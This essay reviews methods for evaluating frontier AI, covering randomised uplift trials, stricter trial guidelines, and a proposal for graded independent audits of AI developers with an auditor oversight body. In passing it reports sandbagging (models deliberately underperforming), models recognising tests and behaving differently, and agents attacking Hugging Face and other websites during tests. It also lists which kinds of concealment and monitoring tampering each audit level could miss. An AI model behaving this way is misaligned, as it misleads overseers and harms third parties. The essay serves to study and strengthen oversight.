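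Researchers studying misuse can't enrol real attackers, however large their budget, so they use students or professionals, whose motives and constraints differ. Cost forces similar substitutions in other studies. One interviewee recruited law students because practising lawyers were too expensive.

Participants' expectations can also affect the results. Researchers can hide who has a chatbot from the people who grade the work, but not from the participants, who may try harder or give up sooner because they know. This is a flaw if the trial is meant to measure what the model itself contributes, but not if it is meant to measure AI's effect in a workplace, where enthusiasm for AI is part of that effect.

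One interviewee complained that developers' reports on their studies often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week. And when a reviewer asks how a newer model would have done, the researchers have to recruit new people, whereas they could simply rerun a benchmark.

### Remedies and their price

Paskov and colleagues acknowledge that all the remedies they collected have drawbacks. Shared libraries of tasks would spread the expense of designing good ones and make studies easier to compare, but they could also lead everyone to measure what is convenient instead of what matters. Agreed control conditions for common settings would also make studies easier to compare, but they would need regular updating as everyday tools change, and after each update new results would no longer be comparable with older ones.

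Fixing the model version prevents silent updates from changing the model during a trial. But researchers need the developer's cooperation to do this, and a long trial may produce a precise result about a model that few people still use.

Phased roll-outs are the cheapest option. Companies often give a new product to some customers before others, and if the order is unrelated to the customers' abilities, researchers can compare early and late recipients much as they would in a trial. This suits questions about productivity but is little use for questions about misuse, and it leaves the company in control of the data. Under tiered disclosure, vetted readers would see sensitive details and the public would see a summary. This would allow some scrutiny of trials that now stay secret, though the public would have to trust the vetted readers.

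### Why construct validity comes first

The 2024 paper treated construct validity as part of external validity. In the interview study, Paskov and colleagues make it a separate category and call it "logically prior to, and distinct from" the question of whether the causal assumptions hold.

The reasoning is sound, because a researcher has to know what two things are before claiming that one caused the other. If "access to the model" covered three different versions, and "ability to cause harm" meant a score on a quiz, perfect randomisation would give an unbiased estimate of how a mix of versions affects quiz scores. External validity would not help, because the same quiz result could hold in every country and every year and researchers might still learn nothing from it about harm.

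The new scheme comes from a social science tradition associated with the psychologist Donald Campbell. Economists took internal and external validity from it but largely dropped construct validity, so Paskov's training in economics may explain the 2024 arrangement. The new scheme brings her closer to the critics who draw on psychology.

Campbell's tradition has a fourth category, statistical conclusion validity, which covers whether the data are strong enough to support the claimed effect. Paskov and colleagues leave it out because their interviewees described other kinds of problems. That is a weak reason, since researchers may not notice that their samples are too small. A trial of the median size, with 110 people in two equal groups and success or failure as the outcome, would detect the 20-point effect in the earlier example only 57% of the time, and the contaminated 15-point effect only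 36%. Finer outcome measures would improve those odds, but the category should still be included.

### Stricter rules for trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* restores the missing category and adds a fifth, on openness and repeatability. It offers 33 guidelines for addressing the kinds of problems the interview study describes. It sets no fixed hierarchy among the five principles, which is compatible with Paskov's view because a question can be asked first without mattering more than the others. The paper makes much the same point when it uses the phrase "a credible answer to the wrong question" to describe a well-identified effect on a badly chosen measure.

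They also complain that leading organisations use "uplift" inconsistently. The 2025 RAND guide applies the word to any gain in human performance from AI. The UK's institute has used it for help to people who want to cause harm. Anthropic uses it similarly but doesn't define a method, and OpenAI has used it for improvements between model versions, which involve no human participants. A policymaker who combined "uplift" results from all four would be mixing different measurements. Paskov and colleagues accept that the term is a misnomer, citing METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down, but keep it because policy circles already use it.

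Under the framework, researchers would state who took part, what AI access the participants had, what the comparison was, how large the effect was and over what period. This would be easy to adopt and would expose many exaggerated claims.

Under the framework, new claims about AI's effects should have a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. This means that if AI had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one observed would appear in fewer than 1 in 200 trials. Meeting this threshold takes about 70% more participants for the same 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The rule makes sense for claims that AI raises productivity, where a false positive could mislead a whole field, but it is harder to defend for serious misuse, where missing a real effect may be much worse than a false alarm. Nobody has yet tested whether following the framework improves studies, and its authors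 want expert review and pilot tests before anyone uses it for policy.

### Relying on several studies

Paskov and colleagues conclude that policy should rest on agreement between several studies with different designs. A short laboratory trial keeps the groups apart but is artificial, while a long workplace trial is realistic but vulnerable to leakage between groups and to model updates. A finding supported by both is more credible than one supported by either alone. Evidence from other fields also supports caution about single results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites research finding that when social and behavioural scientists repeat a study with new data, the effect is typically less than half its original size.

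Agreement between studies is much weaker evidence when they share a flaw. Three trials could agree closely and all underestimate AI's effect because their control groups secretly had access to chatbots. Paskov and colleagues ask for complementary designs, which is the right remedy, but they give no rule for how many studies are enough or what to do when the results conflict.

Time is the bigger obstacle. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a careful, preregistered trial that compared novices using AI with novices using only the internet. The researchers ran 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. The models dated from mid-2025, and developers had moved on to newer ones by the time the paper appeared in February 2026. Several such trials with different designs would take even longer, unless different teams ran them at the same time.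 Paskov and colleagues want public and philanthropic funders to pay for shared infrastructure and for studies of several models at once, because no single organisation has much reason to fund them.

Trials of older models still provide some evidence about newer ones, mainly when they find that a model helped. If a 2025 model gave novices substantial help, a more capable successor probably does too, unless its safeguards have improved. A finding of no help is very little evidence about the successor. Trials could also show which cheaper tests to trust. If benchmark scores tracked human uplift across several models, evaluators would have some basis for using the benchmark on the next one, though they would have to keep checking that the relationship held.

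None of this produces convergent evidence in the weeks before a release, so somebody has to decide whether to release the model without it. Slow trials delay the release if the developer must first show that the model is safe, but not if the developer may release it until the evidence converges against it. The interview study leaves the choice between these two rules to policymakers.

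## Independent audits and the use of results in policy

Whichever rule policymakers choose, much of their evidence will come from the company that wants to release the model. Outsiders can rarely check this evidence because many of the details are confidential. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors see those details and report whether the evidence supports the company's claims.

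Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, led the paper. Paskov is one of its 48 authors, as is Lisa Soder, who co-wrote the 2024 taskforce proposal. The paper states that, apart from Brundage, its authors don't necessarily endorse every claim, so some claims may not reflect Paskov's view.

In frontier AI auditing, third parties with access to non-public information check a leading developer's safety and security claims and practices. The paper counts a model as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best, and it deals mainly with models that companies don't release for download. Auditors would look at misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft or tampering, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence.

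### Why testing one model is not enough

The 2024 diagnosis was mostly about whether test results were right. Brundage and colleagues add that a result can be right about one model while people draw the wrong conclusion about the company. They call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

An auditor may examine a company's flagship product while the company runs a riskier model internally. The company may also change the system prompt, filters or tools after the audit, so that customers use a different system from the one the auditor tested, with the same underlying model. Safe parts can also combine into something unsafe. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request may still help someone who splits the job into harmless-looking pieces across several accounts. Finally, even if a company protects its public product well, a thief could steal poorly secured model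 weights and run the model without the safeguards the auditor approved, much as anyone could with Llama 3, whose weights are public.

Auditors would therefore examine the company as a whole, from three angles:

- **Models and systems**, including unreleased models and versions made for particular customers.
- **Computing hardware**, including how much the company has and what it uses it for. Unexplained use could point to a training run that the auditors don't know about.
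- **Governance**, including who approves releases, how the company handles incidents, and whether staff cut corners. This also helps auditors judge how far to trust the documents they receive.

The argument is convincing in principle, but it rests on examples and comparisons with other industries. The paper says abstraction errors are not rare, yet it doesn't measure how often they have misled anyone.

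### Four levels of assurance

An audit could involve anything from three weeks of testing to years of inspection, so the paper grades audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL). The grade describes how much confidence an audit can support, not how safe the company is. For example, an AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Time and access | What it can establish | What it could miss |
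|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, its written reasoning, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; hidden systems; concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to the model's internals, versions without safeguards, computing and decision records, staff across several teams | Carelessness; selective reporting of results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
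| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, training data, relevant staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring or hardware; collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

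Brundage and colleagues propose AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier AI because it matches the best current practice and auditors can do it now. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first examples. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit at this level would cost $300,000 to $600,000.

AAL-1 leaves the most important problem from 2024 unsolved. In the paper's example of an AAL-1 finding, three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. According to the paper, such a test can miss abilities that need skilled elicitation, so this negative result would be a poor basis for releasing a model that might be dangerous.

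AAL-2 is the near-term goal for the leading developers, which the paper suggests might mean those no more than three months behind the best performance. At this level auditors rely less on the company's word. They rerun some of its internal tests, attack the model with its safeguards removed, and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. They also investigate sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. They still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. The paper estimated the cost at $1 million or more and expected AAL-2 to be ready by early to mid-2026, if companies and auditors invested in common methods and ways to protect trade secrets.

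At the higher levels, auditors would have to do without most of that trust, which is why those levels weren't feasible when the paper appeared. An auditor would have to show that nothing important was missing from the evidence. This is hard because somebody can switch off a safety feature in a moment, or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Auditors would need to account for the company's computing power and keep monitoring it, since a complete finding could become incomplete within a day.

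They would also face a problem familiar from arms control, where the information that would convince a sceptic is often too sensitive to share. One possible solution is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets a company prove a fact about its data without revealing anything else. These proofs still need too much computation for practical use at scale. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested another approach, which runs evaluations inside protected hardware so that neither side sees the other's secrets. They tested it only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

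The paper suggests that AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, with each engagement costing several million dollars a year. Both dates assume significant investment starting soon, which the paper was meant to encourage, so they are closer to targets than forecasts. The most demanding use it describes for AAL-4 is checking whether the US and China are keeping to an agreement on AI safety.

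### Rules for auditors and their findings

The paper's rules on independence come largely from finance. Lead auditors would hold no direct shares in the company they audit, and everyone else on the audit would disclose theirs. People moving between auditors and developers would wait through a cooling-off period. Payment would not depend on the findings, and no single client would provide a large share of an auditor's income.

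A limit on the share of an auditor's fees that comes from one client would be hard to meet in AI. Accountancy rules often set the threshold for concern at 10% or 15%. If all clients pay equally, a firm needs at least seven to keep each below 15%, and at least eleven to keep each below 10%. Few companies build frontier models, and no auditor will work for all of them. The paper suggests that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other kinds of work.

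The paper recommends much of the rigour that Paskov and colleagues had asked of evaluators, including advance registration, reproducibility and construct validity. It also recommends that auditors choose their own measures and that they test models under conditions like those of real use. Companies would promise not to keep the test questions or train on them without permission, and auditors could plant marked data to catch companies that broke the promise. Some models now often identify their situation as a possible test, as the UK's AI Security Institute found with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, so their behaviour in tests is a weaker guide to their behaviour in real use.

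Each finding would also list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and would expire automatically if those conditions changed materially. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, hold extra reviews after releases or serious incidents, and use software to watch for daily changes. This is a sensible response to the unannounced updates that disrupt randomised trials, but nobody has agreed how large a change should cancel a finding. The threshold must be high enough that findings don't lapse constantly, but low enough that they still describe the current system.

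An audit report would state its scope, anything it excluded and why, its assurance level, its conclusions and reservations, its reasoning, and recommended fixes. The company could correct factual errors, and its objections would go on record where appropriate. The company's board would receive the full report, and the public would see a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair. If a company refused access without a good reason, auditors would draw an unfavourable conclusion.

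### An auditor of auditors

To enforce these rules, the paper proposes a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a US non-profit that Congress created after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The AI body would set standards, accredit auditors and inspect their work, perhaps by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. It could fine auditors or revoke their accreditation. A government would give final approval to the standards, and many of the body's board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

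The 2024 taskforce paper drew on the same model, but its taskforce would have sat inside the EU's institutions and audited evaluations itself. The 2026 proposal leaves the audits to private organisations and has the oversight body check them. That body could also pay more than a government does. The newer design is better because it eases two of the taskforce's main weaknesses, low pay and a heavy workload.

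It would still need legislation, which the authors expect to take time. Until then, they hope that customers, investors and insurers will press companies to accept audits. They also want governments to require audits before buying AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence. They acknowledge that conflicts of interest persisted in accounting after the reforms that created the PCAOB, so the financial precedent isn't entirely reassuring.

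Auditors also need standards to audit against. Existing laws often require a company to have a safety policy but set few requirements for its contents. An excellent audit might therefore confirm only that a company had followed a weak policy. The paper notes this lack of standards but doesn't propose any.

### Who decides, who pays and who does the work

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published five months before the auditing paper, gives outsiders a more limited role. The Forum, which represents companies that develop frontier models, says outside assessments complement internal safety processes but do not replace them, because internal teams know their own systems best. Outsiders can repeat a company's tests, try different methods or supply missing expertise. For models far from dangerous thresholds, the Forum thinks targeted checks of the company's own work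 may be enough.

Brundage and colleagues agree that audits should not replace internal safety work, but they disagree with the Forum about who should decide when an outside check is necessary. The Forum describes developers bringing in assessors where they consider it appropriate, while Brundage and colleagues want every frontier developer to undergo at least an AAL-1 audit. They argue that the company deciding whether a model is safe also wants to release it quickly. Optional audits would let careless companies avoid a cost that careful ones bear. This is a strong reply to the Forum. The Forum is right that outsiders start with less knowledge, but that is also a reason to give them more time and access.

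Both sides support better standards. The American standards organisation ANSI (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, welcomed work on a standard for managing frontier AI risks.

Payment is a more difficult problem, because an auditor that hopes for more work from a company has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues say that fees independent of the findings would not solve this, since the auditor may still fear losing future work or access. They discuss payment by insurers, regulators, downstream customers or an industry levy, but don't choose between these options because there is little evidence about how well they work. They want progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, and would already forbid the audited company to pay for audits at AAL-3 and above.

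Insurers look like attractive funders for audits because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But the paper also reports that some are excluding harms from AI, and an insurer that won't pay for a disaster has much less reason to fund an audit. Another proposal, in Tech Policy Press, is for frontier companies to pool money in an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the first members together and supply the initial capital. Companies would no longer pay their own auditors directly, but the industry could still influence the fund as a group.

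Auditors find it hard to avoid depending on the company they investigate, as a recent case shows. METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), the investigation used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI for its models. METR also used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. An investigation on that scale requires either a large budget or the company's goodwill, though this doesn't show that METR softened its findings.

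The shortage of auditors limits what independent audits can do. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff testing frontier AI for safety. METR had roughly 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research 15 to 20. Brundage and colleagues propose bringing in security and accounting firms as subcontractors, training academic researchers, and accrediting people at several levels of skill. They also want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, because a small auditor might refuse a risky job if one lawsuit could ruin it.

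They think these measures could make broad coverage possible at the lower levels, but not yet at the highest. This seems plausible for AAL-1, though the paper warns that a sudden legal requirement could also produce a rush of cheap, shallow audits. The shortage of qualified evaluators can even excuse companies from outside checks. The paper notes that the EU's Code of Practice requires its signatories to obtain independent evaluations only if they can find evaluators who are qualified.

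### AVERI and California in 2026

Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) alongside the paper in January 2026. Fortune (2026) describes it as a non-profit that campaigns for outside audits and is working on standards for them. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls it a think tank that will run some pilot audits but doesn't aim to become a major auditor.

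AVERI has interests of its own. Its funders include the AI Underwriting Company, which is developing insurance standards for AI, and several current and former employees of frontier developers. Brundage says that no single donor provides most of its money. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others have also offered AVERI free use of their models.

Paskov wasn't on the staff list at the launch, but she has since become AVERI's Director of Standards. On her Foresight Institute page, she describes her work as running from measurement methods to audit and assurance, and the job combines the two. Some AVERI staff had already helped write AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations. It covers topics including evaluators' access, independence and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants AVERI to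 help develop a more detailed "gold standard".

According to Paskov's MATS profile, she led the section on resilience in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and her research has appeared in outlets including Carnegie and the journal *Science*. The profile doesn't give titles for this research or name any standard that AVERI has published under her direction.

California has started building a system for approving auditors. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on the subject. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the first gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The agency must also consult working groups on standards, and approved organisations will report to it every year.

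The other law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* analyses an earlier version, under which auditors must enrol from January 2027 before they carry out any audit that state law requires. That rule relies on other laws to require the audits. SB 813, according to its official summary, likewise gives duties to the agency and the approved organisations but none to developers. California has therefore done more to decide who may audit than to require companies to accept an audit.

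Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who worked on both laws, shares the concern about money raised in the auditing paper. She told CalMatters that evaluators were being careful about what they said "because we want them to let us back in". The interview appears in Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), which also reports that the heads of leading AI companies promised independent evaluations after their agents attacked business and government websites during tests.

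Newsom also asked a group of experts to report in November on whether the state should set standards for an adequate AI audit. The group was also to advise on whether developers of the most powerful systems should be required to have evaluators embedded in the company. US regulators already use this arrangement for nuclear power plants and the largest financial institutions. Brundage and colleagues suggest it as a way to monitor companies continuously while the technical tools for AAL-3 and AAL-4 are unfinished.
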